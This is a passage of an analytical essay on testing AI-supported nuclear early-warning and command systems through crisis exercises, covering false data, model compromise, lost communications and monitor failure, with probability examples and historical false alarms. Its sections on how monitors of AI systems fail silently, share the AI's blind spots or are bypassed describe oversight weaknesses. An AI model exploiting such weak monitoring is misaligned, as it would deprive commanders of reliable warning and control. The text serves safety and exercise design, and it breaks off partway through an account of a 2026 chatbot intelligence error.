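# Crisis exercises for AI-supported nuclear warning and command systems: testing false data, model compromise, communications loss and monitor failure

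## Nuclear warning systems, the AI within them, and the four faults

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, links, procedures and people that carries warnings of attack to a country's leaders and their orders to its nuclear forces. Early warning is the part of NC3 that detects a possible missile attack and assesses whether it is real. Much of the American and Russian equipment dates from the Cold War. Both countries are replacing it while armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI) for much of their other work, and by some accounts warning systems already use a little AI.

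A crisis exercise is one way to find out how such a system and its users behave when something goes wrong. A crew works through an invented emergency while exercise staff control what the crew sees. Four faults matter most here: false data, an altered AI model, failed communications links, and a failed check on the AI.

### From sensor to order

In the United States, a warning usually starts when infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile's exhaust. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, expects the first sign of an attack to come from one family of these satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System. Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of theाprevious generation, the Defense Support Program, a 1970s design. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed into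 view, and crews judge whether the satellite and radar data agree.

Confirming a warning with two different kinds of sensor is called dual phenomenology. It works because the things that fool one kind seldom fool the other. A glint of sunlight may look like a launch to an infrared camera, but it returns no radar echo. Both kinds of sensor must be pointed the right way, however, and Hays notes that the closure of south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia has left the country more exposed on that side, where the second confirmation could presumably come late or not at all. He also raises a problem with the newer, more numerous satellites now going up, which is how much weight a crew should give to a satellite that has not passed a formal nuclear certification. The older infrared system has passed one, and its signal alone might be enough to wake the president.

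If the warning still appears credible after this first check, officers convene a series of conferences over secure lines, beginning with one to assess the warning data. If the evidence strengthens, participants in a missile attack conference confirm the details of the launch and review the response options. These calls link the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. The president, who alone can order nuclear use, proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses among prepared options. Participants in a final conference oversee the transmission of the order, a short encrypted message sent by several radio and satellite paths at once. In the false alarm of 1979, the process stopped at the first conference.

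All of these steps must fit into 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, by Hays's figures, and into only minutes for a missile from a nearby submarine or a hypersonic weapon. Hays does not say how long each step takes, and the times would change with the launch point. In a debate that Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* covered in early 2025, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro said that each minute spent working out what is happening leaves one less for the judgement itself. A new AI tool that the Pentagon wants for missile threats should show data within five seconds of their arrival, which is less than one per cent of a 15-minute warning. Most of the time must therefore go on people checking, calling and talking, so an exercise that gives its players an hour to discuss one alert leaves out the time pressure that makes the job hard.

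American doctrine requires the whole chain to maintain both positive control, meaning that nuclear weapons will work when the president orders their use, and negative control, meaning that they will never work otherwise. Faults bring the two into conflict. A crew that dismisses every alarm will never help to start a war by mistake, but it will also fail to pass on warning of a real attack. The United States deliberately leaves vague whether it would retaliate on warning, after the first explosions, or after riding out the whole attack, and the harm a false warning could do depends on which it would choose. Sensors aboard GPS satellites would register the explosions, but that confirmation would come too late for a leader deciding on warning.

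### Where the AI is

Accounts of how much AI this chain contains contradict one another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of some thirty officials, academics and other specialists. They broadly agreed that AI was already part of NC3, mainly in early warning and in signal processing, which turns raw sensor returns into usable tracks. The summary gives the example of "classic" AI, meaning programs that follow rules written by people, combining data from several command centres for tactical warning. Participants thought the military was probably exploring machine learning as well, but could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Yet a month before the workshop, Breaking Defense had described nuclear command as off-limits to AI, and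 Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Shanahan's view deserves weight because he is a retired lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre.

Much of the conflict probably comes from different definitions of AI. Early warning has long used AI if the term includes rule-based programs that merge radar and satellite tracks, but the public record contains almost nothing on models that learned their behaviour from data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the present systems in a way that fits both definitions: semi-automated technology detects and tracks possible launches, and human operators interpret what it shows.

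Official statements are mostly about intentions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, spoke at the command's 2026 symposium about modernising NC3 and integrating AI, but Salem's account in *STRATCOM* lists these as separate projects. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military AI, judged in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They named one exception, the use of AI for the cybersecurity of NC3.

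Plans for AI closer to the sensors are more concrete. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. According to Agahi, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to decide whether it is likely to be a missile. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, described the tool with the five-second limit in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for bids that closed on 24 September 2026. The tool is meant to combine radar, satellite imagery, video and classified reports into alerts with confidence scores, and to show its reasoning and data sources. The alerts may go to an analyst, to a person supervising the process, or into automated workflows. The call covers space and missile threats in general, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to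 identify space and missile threats* (2026) discussed it in the context of the missile and drone wars in Ukraine and Iran. It therefore does not appear to be an order for a nuclear warning system, although the same radars and satellites often serve both purposes.

Other uses are only proposals. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, has given the example of an application that would immediately tell a missile-warning unit what type of missile it is tracking. Agahi also discusses using AI to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and to search sensor readings for patterns that point to a broken sensor.

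Some claims about AI in nuclear warning and command systems are inferences. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to enter mainly through strategic warning (the early detection of threats) and decision support (software that summarises, assesses or recommends while a person decides). They call it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI is under way, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. This inference seems stronger than the evidence for it, because trying out a language model on research tasks in a laboratory is very different from relying on one in a warning centre. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* likewise argues from contracts and commanders' remarks that AI is coming to the systems that predict a launch.

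The case for decision support is that it would save time. Mineiro argued in the debate that classifying a launch and its flight path faster would give the president longer to think. Scharre, on the other side, replied that there is no data set of nuclear wars, so a crisis would involve conditions the model had not been trained on. Scharre also warned that users might stop checking a model that had performed well in peacetime. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop added that faster analysis might speed up everyone's decisions, leaving no extra time to think. None of these claims has been publicly tested in a warning centre.

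For other countries, public sources describe the structure of NC3 far better than its software. Saltini and colleagues describe a Russian system as sprawling and as old as the American one, and a simpler Chinese system that can take new technology without refitting Cold War hardware. India and Pakistan concentrate command in a few centres close to their political leaders, which raises concern that a single failure could disable much of the system. These descriptions don't show where AI is in use. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop heard that, without facts, states may assume the worst about each other, including that a rival has tied its launch system to automated warning.

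The American NC3 network contains more than 200 separate systems by some estimates. The list of AI programs is secret, and the rules for certifying NC3 systems and official information about alert levels are classified. An outsider who designs an exercise therefore has to invent a plausible AI component and screen, and can't know how closely either resembles the real one.

### Human control and the four faults

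The stated policy on who decides is fairly clear. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress stated in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". Cotton went further in his 2025 testimony and promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp still considered the 2024 agreement a first step, with much work left to do. These commitments concern who acts, and a president who freely orders a strike because of false information would still meet the terms of the Biden–Xi agreement. Shanahan worries most about such errors,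 because AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems, outside NC3 proper, can create false confidence in what leaders are told, and they may not know that AI was involved. Cotton's promise comes closest to addressing this problem because it covers "informing" decisions, but an officer who approves an AI summary with no means of checking it would still count as a human in the loop.

The information can become unreliable at several points. False data are inputs that do not match the world because of error, leaked exercise material or deception. They can reach an AI that is working properly. Model compromise is a change to an AI model, its training data or its software that makes its output wrong in ways its owner did not intend, even when the sensors are working properly. Communications loss means that links between sensors, analysts, leaders and forces are cut, delayed or corrupted.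 The monitor is the person or program that checks whether the AI system is working properly. Monitor failure means that the monitor misses a fault, reports one that does not exist, or stops working without anyone noticing.

Each fault can announce itself or stay silent, and the crew's experience of the two is quite different.

| Fault | What the crew sees when the fault announces itself | What the crew sees when it does not |
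| --- | --- | --- |
| False data | Missile tracks appear with an "exercise" label still attached | Missile tracks appear in the right format with a high confidence score, though nobody has launched anything |
| Model compromise | The AI's summary contradicts itself from one line to the next | A fluent summary describes an attack as a routine test launch, while the raw readings point the other way |
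| Communications loss | A radar feed goes blank and a warning light comes on | The last radar picture stays on the screen, four minutes old, and looks live |
| Monitor failure | The status panel reads "monitor offline" | The status panel stays green while the AI's assessments get worse |

When a fault is obvious, such as a blank screen, the crew must switch before the warning time runs out to the fallback, the procedure for working when the AI system is distrusted or unavailable. If the fault is silent, they first have to notice it without any prompt on the screen. An exercise that used only blank screens would measure how well crews follow a checklist, but not whether they notice silent faults.

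Silent faults encourage automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to doubt. Visible faults can cause algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's output because a machine produced it, even when it is right. Monitor failure needs separate attention because it changes the other three faults. A failed monitor can make an otherwise visible fault silent, and a monitor that raises false alarms can lead a crew to stop using a sound system during a real attack.

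Data fusion also creates a weakness in the two-sensor practice. If satellite and radar data both pass through one AI program before anyone sees them, an error in that program may make the sensors appear to agree when they don't. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or misleads several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Hays lists preserving corroboration from independent sensors among the requirements for fusion software. A crew's ability to tell that this corroboration had failed would depend on whether they could still call up each feed separately and had time to do so.

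### Kinds of exercise

Different kinds of exercise produce very different evidence. In a tabletop exercise, the players sit together, hear a scenario in stages and discuss what they would do. Saltini and colleagues wrote their primer to prepare people for this kind of scenario work. Tabletops are cheap and can attract senior people, but they often represent the AI with a paragraph that somebody reads aloud. A command-post exercise puts staff at their usual posts with their own procedures, screens and telephones, but the forces they command are simulated. In a live exercise, real forces move as well.

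Other formats serve narrower purposes. An operational test measures whether equipment works when ordinary crews use it under realistic conditions. In a red-team test, a group tries to deceive or break the system to find failures its designers had not thought of. In an experimental wargame, players make decisions in a simulated conflict, and researchers run it many times with one condition changed to compare the results. A command-post exercise with a working AI system looks like the best fit for the four faults, because the people, screens, communications links and time pressure can all be close to the real thing. No published exercise appears to have tested a working AI system and a trained crew against all four. Even a very good exercise would leave a lot out. Shanahan calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient", arguing that no current model or simulation captures the whole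 nuclear enterprise in a real crisis.

Whatever the format, the staff need to keep the ground truth, which is what is really happening in the scenario, separate from what the players see. The staff know the ground truth and the players do not. An inject is an event or piece of information that the staff insert. For example, the ground truth might be that a foreign state has launched a weather satellite, while the inject is an AI summary that reports one missile heading for North America. If the crew takes six minutes to reject the warning, the staff need a control arm to judge whether that is slow. In the control arm, other crews face the same launch with a correct AI summary or with no AI at all. If those crews also take six minutes, the false summary added no delay. If they take two, it added four minutes out of a possible fifteen. Some runs also need a ground truth in which the attack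 is real, because otherwise a crew that had learned to disbelieve every alert would get a perfect score.

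## What probability and accident theory predict

How far a crew ought to believe an alert depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, how reliably the sensors report real attacks, and how often they report attacks that are not happening. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines these numbers:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the alert arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this alert if there is an attack, divided by the probability of getting it if there is none. An alert that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

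### Two alarms and a shared fault

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since the real ones are secret or unknown. Suppose the chance of an attack at a given moment is 1 in 10,000. A satellite and a radar each detect 99% of attacks, and each gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack. An alarm from either one is therefore 99 times as likely during an attack as at other times (a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.01). A single alarm raises the odds of an attack from 1 to 9,999 to 99 to 9,999, which is a chance of about 1%. Almost all of an accurate sensor's alarms are false here because moments without an attack far outnumber attacks.

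If the two sensors err independently, their ratios multiply. Two alarms have a combined ratio of 99 × 99 = 9,801, which raises the chance of an attack to 49.5%, so even when two excellent sensors agree, an attack is only about as likely as a false alarm.

If the sensors also share a fault that makes both alarm together once in every 1,000 quiet moments, the rate of false double alarms rises from 1 in 10,000, from coincidence alone, to 11 in 10,000. The ratio falls to about 891 and the chance of an attack to about 8%. If the second sensor only repeats the first, its alarm adds no information and the chance stays at about 1%. The table counts the double alarms in a million moments, 100 of which are real attacks.

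| Relation between the sensors | Double alarms during attacks | Double alarms in quiet moments | Chance that a double alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
| Shared fault, 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 1,100 | 8% |
| Second repeats the first | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

In every row, the crew sees only that two sensors agree. Testing each sensor on its own would hardly reveal the shared fault, because the fault raises each one's false-alarm rate only from 1% to about 1.1%. Better sensors would not help much either, since halving both individual false-alarm rates while the shared fault remains raises the 8% only to just under 9%.

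An AI fusion program can introduce this kind of fault. Wrongly reporting agreement once in 1,000 quiet moments, an error rate most people would call excellent, would move the crew from the top row of the table to the middle one. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) lists both "multiple phenomenology" and "all-source intelligence fusion" as countermeasures against false and missed warnings, but fusion can undo the protection that multiple phenomenology provides.

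A monitor that reads the same merged data has a similar weakness. If it shows green equally often for real and false double alarms, its ratio is 1 and a green light leaves the probability at 8%. A simpler monitor that reads the raw radar return could do much better. If it showed green for 95% of real double alarms and only 10% of false ones, its ratio would be 9.5 and a green light would raise the probability from 8% to about 46%.

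The probability that an alarm signals a real attack depends as much on the prior probability of attack as on the sensors. In a severe crisis that prior might be 1 in 100, in which case a single alarm would raise the probability to 50% and two independent alarms would raise it to 99%. This is a problem for exercises because players who have come to take part in a nuclear emergency expect an attack far more than a watch crew does on an ordinary night, so they may believe an alert that a real crew would doubt. Long uneventful stretches before the alert would reduce this effect but probably not remove it.

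### How backups fail together

Engineers have often assumed that failures are independent because this makes a system look very safe on paper. As *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains, if one part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, two independent parts have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing, and engineers can claim this figure without running the enormous test needed to confirm it. The paper also describes a 1982 British Airways flight in which volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747. Confident in the backups, the industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault, and so to disbelieve a true warning.

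*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes between failures that spread from one part to the next and failures with a common outside cause. The ash cloud was an outside cause. In 1989 a failure spread through a DC-10 when shrapnel from an exploding engine cut all three of its hydraulic systems. The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost in 1996 because its main and backup guidance computers were identical, and the same software error shut both down within milliseconds of each other. An AI warning tool and its monitor could also fail together if both came from the same underlying model.

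Backups also need a manager to decide which of their outputs to use, and Downer points out that this manager can become a single point of failure. Giving the manager its own backup only creates the need for another manager. An AI fusion program does this job for the sensors, so it should meet the same standard as the warning itself, even if the contract describes it as decision support.

Reports from people can also lose their independence. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer model of the 1980s meant to warn when the United States was gaining a decisive advantage. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that matched their leaders' fears, and the model's output then reinforced those fears. Even many more reports of this kind would have added little evidence.

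### Normal accidents and high reliability

Two theories of organisations differ on whether good management can control such failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that, in the political scientist Scott Sagan's words, "designers did not anticipate and operators cannot recognize" (quoted in Matthews, *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations*, 2004). Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next with little time or opportunity to intervene. Perrow rated military early warning high on both. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces and used declassified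 archives to document close calls.

High-reliability theory grew out of studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants that had very few accidents. Proponents such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts credit this record to deep technical knowledge, backups, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and front-line staff with the authority to act.

Accident theorists disagree about whether to add safeguards. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane, and high-reliability theorists see such duplication as one reason for carriers' good safety record. Perrow replied that backups make a system harder to understand and encourage people to take risks. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the space shuttle Challenger as an example.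 Its backup seal failed along with the main one, and having a backup had helped persuade managers to launch in the cold.

Sagan later extended the argument to guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) names the three mechanisms behind it: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. His simulation of a guard force supported two of them. In the same way, a monitor could share the AI's blind spots, the crew could leave the checking to the monitor, or commanders could rely on the AI for riskier tasks because it is monitored. Bunn fairly objected, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, that these arguments call for careful thought about numbers but do not show that more guards bring no benefit, and the same applies to monitors.

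High reliability theory and normal accident theory also disagree about exercises. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay that summarises Sagan's account of the first theory, recommends continuous training, learning from near misses and simulating imagined failures. On this view, crews who practise with the four faults should also cope better with faults they have not met. Normal accident theory suggests that the benefit will be narrower, because exercise staff can insert only the failures they have thought of, and the dangerous interactions are the ones that nobody foresaw. Habits also slip between exercises. Matthews describes what the researcher Scott Snook calls "practical drift", in which workers gradually replace demanding procedures with easier ones that work well on normal days. Training crews on single faults and then giving them a combination they have never seen would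 test the two theories' predictions fairly directly.

Each side can explain the other's evidence. High-reliability theorists can point out that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and their critics answer that the near misses show how much of this was luck. Leveson and colleagues complain that Sagan's cases fit either reading, and Lindsay leaves open whether luck or good organisation explains why no false alarm has led to a launch. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that the military had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected.

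Leveson and colleagues resolve part of the dispute by distinguishing random part failures, which backups protect against well, from design mistakes, which they protect against poorly. Spare parts would not have saved the Mars Polar Lander, because every part did what its specification required. The landing legs produced a normal burst of noise as they unfolded, and the software mistook this for touchdown and shut off the engines.

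They also doubt that the high-reliability record applies widely, because the organisations in those studies had stable technology that their staff understood almost completely. Machine-learning software in a warning centre would be neither stable nor so well understood. The carriers were also operating in peacetime, and even the most junior sailor could abort a landing because the plane could go round again. A warning crew has no such safe choice, since dismissing an alert is safe only if no missiles are coming. Normal accident theory therefore seems the better guide to what extra safeguards will do in AI-supported warning. The high-reliability studies still give good reason to expect that practice helps, at least with faults like those in the training.

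Another response is to remove complexity. Leveson and colleagues rank backups among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove hazards and loosen the connections between parts. Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* goes further and would bar AI from the most crucial nuclear systems, on the grounds that nobody can adequately assure its behaviour. A smaller step would be to keep a plain radar display that the AI program cannot alter.

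### When the links fail

The lack of a safe choice is most obvious when communications fail, because positive and negative control then conflict. Lindsay and others call this the always/never problem. A state has to decide in advance what its forces will do if they can no longer hear from their leaders.

If officers in the field do nothing when cut off, a broken cable or a software fault cannot start a war. But an enemy could then disarm the country by cutting the links, without destroying a single missile, which makes the links an attractive target. Leaders who know this may feel pressure to order a launch while they still can. If officers have authority to launch when cut off, attacking the links gains the enemy much less. But an accidental failure, together with a mistaken belief that war has begun, could then lead to a launch that no leader ordered.

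The Soviet Union reportedly sought some of the benefits of both with a system called Perimeter. In the accounts that Horowitz and colleagues draw on, leaders would activate it in a crisis, and its sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it would check its links to the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a period of between 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Former officials disagree about how automatic it was and whether it ever entered service. It was reportedly meant to relieve the pressure on Soviet leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning knowing that retaliation did not depend on their survival. Delegation can therefore reduce the risk that leaders launch hastily but increase the risk that their subordinates launch without authorisation.

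Lost contact is also evidence, so Bayes' rule applies to it. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a link fails in half of all attacks and in 1 of every 100 quiet periods. Losing the link then has a likelihood ratio of 50. During a conventional war that damages the same link in 1 of every 5 periods, the ratio drops to 2.5. Silence is therefore much weaker evidence of a nuclear attack when there is already fighting, which is also when it is likely to be most frightening.

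Hidden damage to the links creates another danger, which Lindsay considers the worst of the 21 routes to escalation he lists. An attacker who has secretly disabled a rival's command system cannot reveal this, because the rival would repair the system. The rival still believes it can retaliate, so it stands firm, while the attacker believes it can win. Both may then choose war over compromise, even if no one panics or misreads a screen.

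### Predictions for an exercise

Combined faults should do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose crews accept 10% of false alerts while the monitor works, because it catches most of them, and make no extra mistakes when the monitor fails but the data are sound. Adding the two effects gives 10%, but crews might accept 70% of false alerts when the monitor is down. An exercise that tested one fault at a time would miss most of the danger. A second fault could also reduce the harm. For example, a crew that loses its data link may telephone the radar site and discover that the AI's picture was false. Distinguishing these outcomes requires runs with each fault alone and runs with both, probably many of each.

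Faults that go unnoticed should do more harm than faults the crew can see. After a double alarm, a crew that knows about the shared fault in the earlier example will put the chance of attack at 8%, while a crew that doesn't know will put it at 49.5%. Downer describes the same problem in aircraft, where a dormant backup can fail unnoticed and leave the plane one fault away from disaster for long periods. Communications loss may be an exception. Most of Lindsay's routes to escalation involve a victim who knows or suspects an attack is under way, and a visible cut can create fear of losing the ability to respond.

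Distrust of the AI should cause errors, just as trust does. A crew that no longer believes the AI's report that radar confirms the satellite warning will treat two independent alarms as one and put the chance of attack at 1% when it is really 49.5%. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry most about false warnings, while Chinese officials worry most about missed attacks. A monitor that often raises false alarms about the AI should lead crews to believe fewer false attack warnings but dismiss more real ones.

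## Real false alarms, outages and a false AI report

Most of the public evidence on how warning crews handle bad information comes from unplanned incidents. Seven of them cover a useful range of faults. Audits, inquiries and declassified records describe most of the American cases in some detail, while accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases come mainly from memoirs and interviews. The account of the latest incident, from 2026, comes from anonymous sources, and it is the only one of the seven that involved modern AI.

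### A recorded exercise and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian headquarters that assesses missile warnings, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from an exercise scenario that had got into the live warning computers. The same attack appeared at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre and its backup centre. All four displays drew on the same NORAD computers, so an officer who phoned another post would have heard that its screen showed the same attack.

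Duty officers took the warning seriously enough to convene a conference on it. They found the error by checking the satellites and radars directly, none of which had detected a launch. This took less than six minutes, according to a diplomatic account from the time cited in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. By then air-defence fighters had left their bases. Sagan, in his study of American close calls, counted at least ten fighters and found that the president's airborne command post had also taken off, without the president.

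The accounts differ on how far the alarm reached the nuclear forces. Sagan found that Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning. In the diplomatic account, no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status and none of the fighters carried nuclear weapons. Both accounts could be correct, since a crew can receive a warning without changing its alert status.

Accounts of the cause also changed. Early ones attributed the alarm to someone loading a training tape by mistake, while later official ones described exercise software running on equipment connected to the live system. Engineers reportedly never reproduced the exact failure. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, examined the episode in *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981). NORAD's computers had entered full service less than two months before the alarm, and its staff had no separate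 place to test software. The Air Force later provided one. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the alarm and wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain about the danger.

Seven months later a hardware fault caused a false alarm in the same network. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. SAC's duty officers phoned NORAD, whose screens showed no attack. But SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, because bombers still on the ground when missiles arrived would be lost.

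SAC's screen cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screen began to show submarine missiles. Officers convened another conference. They had good reason to doubt the displays, because the numbers changed erratically and differed between command posts, and no satellite or radar had detected a launch. The alarm ended within minutes, but an airborne command post in Hawaii had already taken off.

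The cause was a failed 46-cent computer chip. NORAD continually sent messages in the format of an attack warning, with a zero where the number of missiles would go, to check that its links were working. When the chip failed, the equipment replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The chip had corrupted a communications link, but this was also partly a monitor failure because the link's own test messages became the false warning.

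Engineers could not find the fault at once, so they left the equipment in the same configuration, hoping the fault would recur. It did on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The officers had recently seen the same false alarm, but the early steps still went ahead because SAC had designed them to happen before anyone was sure.

Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote that a night-time call told Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, of an all-out attack by 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about to phone the president when another call cancelled the warning. The story, if true, may belong to either year. Gates placed it in 1979, but historians who have studied the declassified records think the alarm of June 1980, which did come at night, may fit better.

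### Sunlight and a research rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. The computer in the control bunker near Moscow gave the report its highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, later said that he had been far from certain but reported a false alarm to his superiors because he thought a real attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the system, which had entered service only the year before, and the operators watching the satellite's images could not see a launch.

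Petrov reached this judgement within minutes. Ground radar could not check it until any missiles had risen above the horizon, about a quarter of an hour after launch, and the radars then detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds when the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields were unusually aligned. There is no public evidence that Soviet forces moved towards a launch, although the warning had begun to travel up the chain of command.

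How much depended on Petrov is disputed, although the popular version credits him with preventing a nuclear war. The story became public only in the 1990s, through the memoirs of his former commander, General Yury Votintsev, and Petrov's own interviews. Details vary between accounts. Pavel Podvig, a historian of Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet leaders would not have launched on a satellite warning alone. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no one person could have started or prevented a war, because the procedures required confirmation from several sources.

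The sceptics are probably right that other safeguards remained. But if Petrov had reported an attack, his report would have reached leaders who were already tense, weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and weeks before the NATO exercise Able Archer 83. They would have had only minutes to wait for radars to confirm or refute it. The incident is reasonable evidence that one officer rejected a high-confidence computer warning, but it doesn't show much about what would have happened if he had believed it.

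In the Norwegian case, the information was accurate but incomplete. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators detected the rocket, and its early flight resembled that of a missile launched from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

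The operators passed the warning up, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to the command system, for the first time. Continued tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. By most accounts, the Russians concluded this in less than ten minutes, well before the rocket came down near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch.

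People also disagree about how dangerous this episode was. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, presented it as one of the closest approaches to nuclear war. Sceptics reply that a single rocket looked little like an attack, that Russia's satellites had shown no mass launch from the United States, and that relations between the two countries were fairly good. Some also suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated his part to look commanding during the unpopular war in Chechnya. No published Russian record settles when the briefcase became active or what it showed him. The undelivered notice is the best-established part of the story, and any large bureaucracy could fail to pass on a message in the same way.

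### Lost missiles and a public alert

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the American land-based force at the time. The crews' consoles showed that the missiles were not responding, and the crews stopped receiving information about whether the missiles were secure and in working order. Nobody received false information, and nobody appears to have mistaken the outage for an attack.

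Crews restored contact by isolating the computers in the underground launch centres, which took about 45 minutes in most accounts and up to an hour in others. The Air Force traced the fault to a circuit card in one centre's computer. That computer had fallen out of step with the other four and blocked them by sending signals out of turn on their shared line. Meanwhile, teams had gone to the silos to check the missiles in person, and word of the failure had reached the Pentagon.

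Officials stressed that the president could still have ordered a launch, because an aircraft with backup controls could have sent the commands. American doctrine calls this positive control. But Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of American nuclear policy, pointed out that the crews had also lost their means of detecting and cancelling an unauthorised launch attempt, which is a matter of negative control.

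The Hawaii alert of 13 January 2018 involved a civilian warning system, not NC3. At 8:07 a.m., people across the state received a phone message saying that a ballistic missile was incoming, that they should take shelter and that this was not a drill. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill at the change of shift by playing a recorded message. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer sent a live alert, although his colleagues understood that the recording was part of a drill.

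Early official statements suggested that the officer had chosen the wrong item on a menu. He maintained that he had believed the attack was real, and the Federal Communications Commission reported his version in its inquiry of April 2018. A clearer menu would prevent a wrong selection, but it would not have stopped someone who meant to send the warning. Requiring two people to approve an alert might have prevented either error, but Hawaii had no such rule.

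Staff discovered the mistake almost at once, when the alert arrived on their own phones, and within about three minutes the military's Pacific Command had confirmed that there was no missile. The corrected phone message went out 38 minutes after the original. The agency had prepared no message for withdrawing a false alarm, and staff spent time working out what they were allowed to send. Meanwhile, people were hiding in bathtubs and storm drains or driving to find their families. The agency would have scored very well in an exercise that timed only how quickly staff recognized the alert as false.

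### The chatbot's nuclear cargo

On 18 September 2026, CNN disclosed a case in which AI produced the false information. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a report circulated through the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

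The report began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. That intelligence had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached a conclusion about the cargo. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst gave the chatbot this mixture. The accounts therefore differ on whether the chatbot only misread evidence that a person had picked or also selected the evidence itself.

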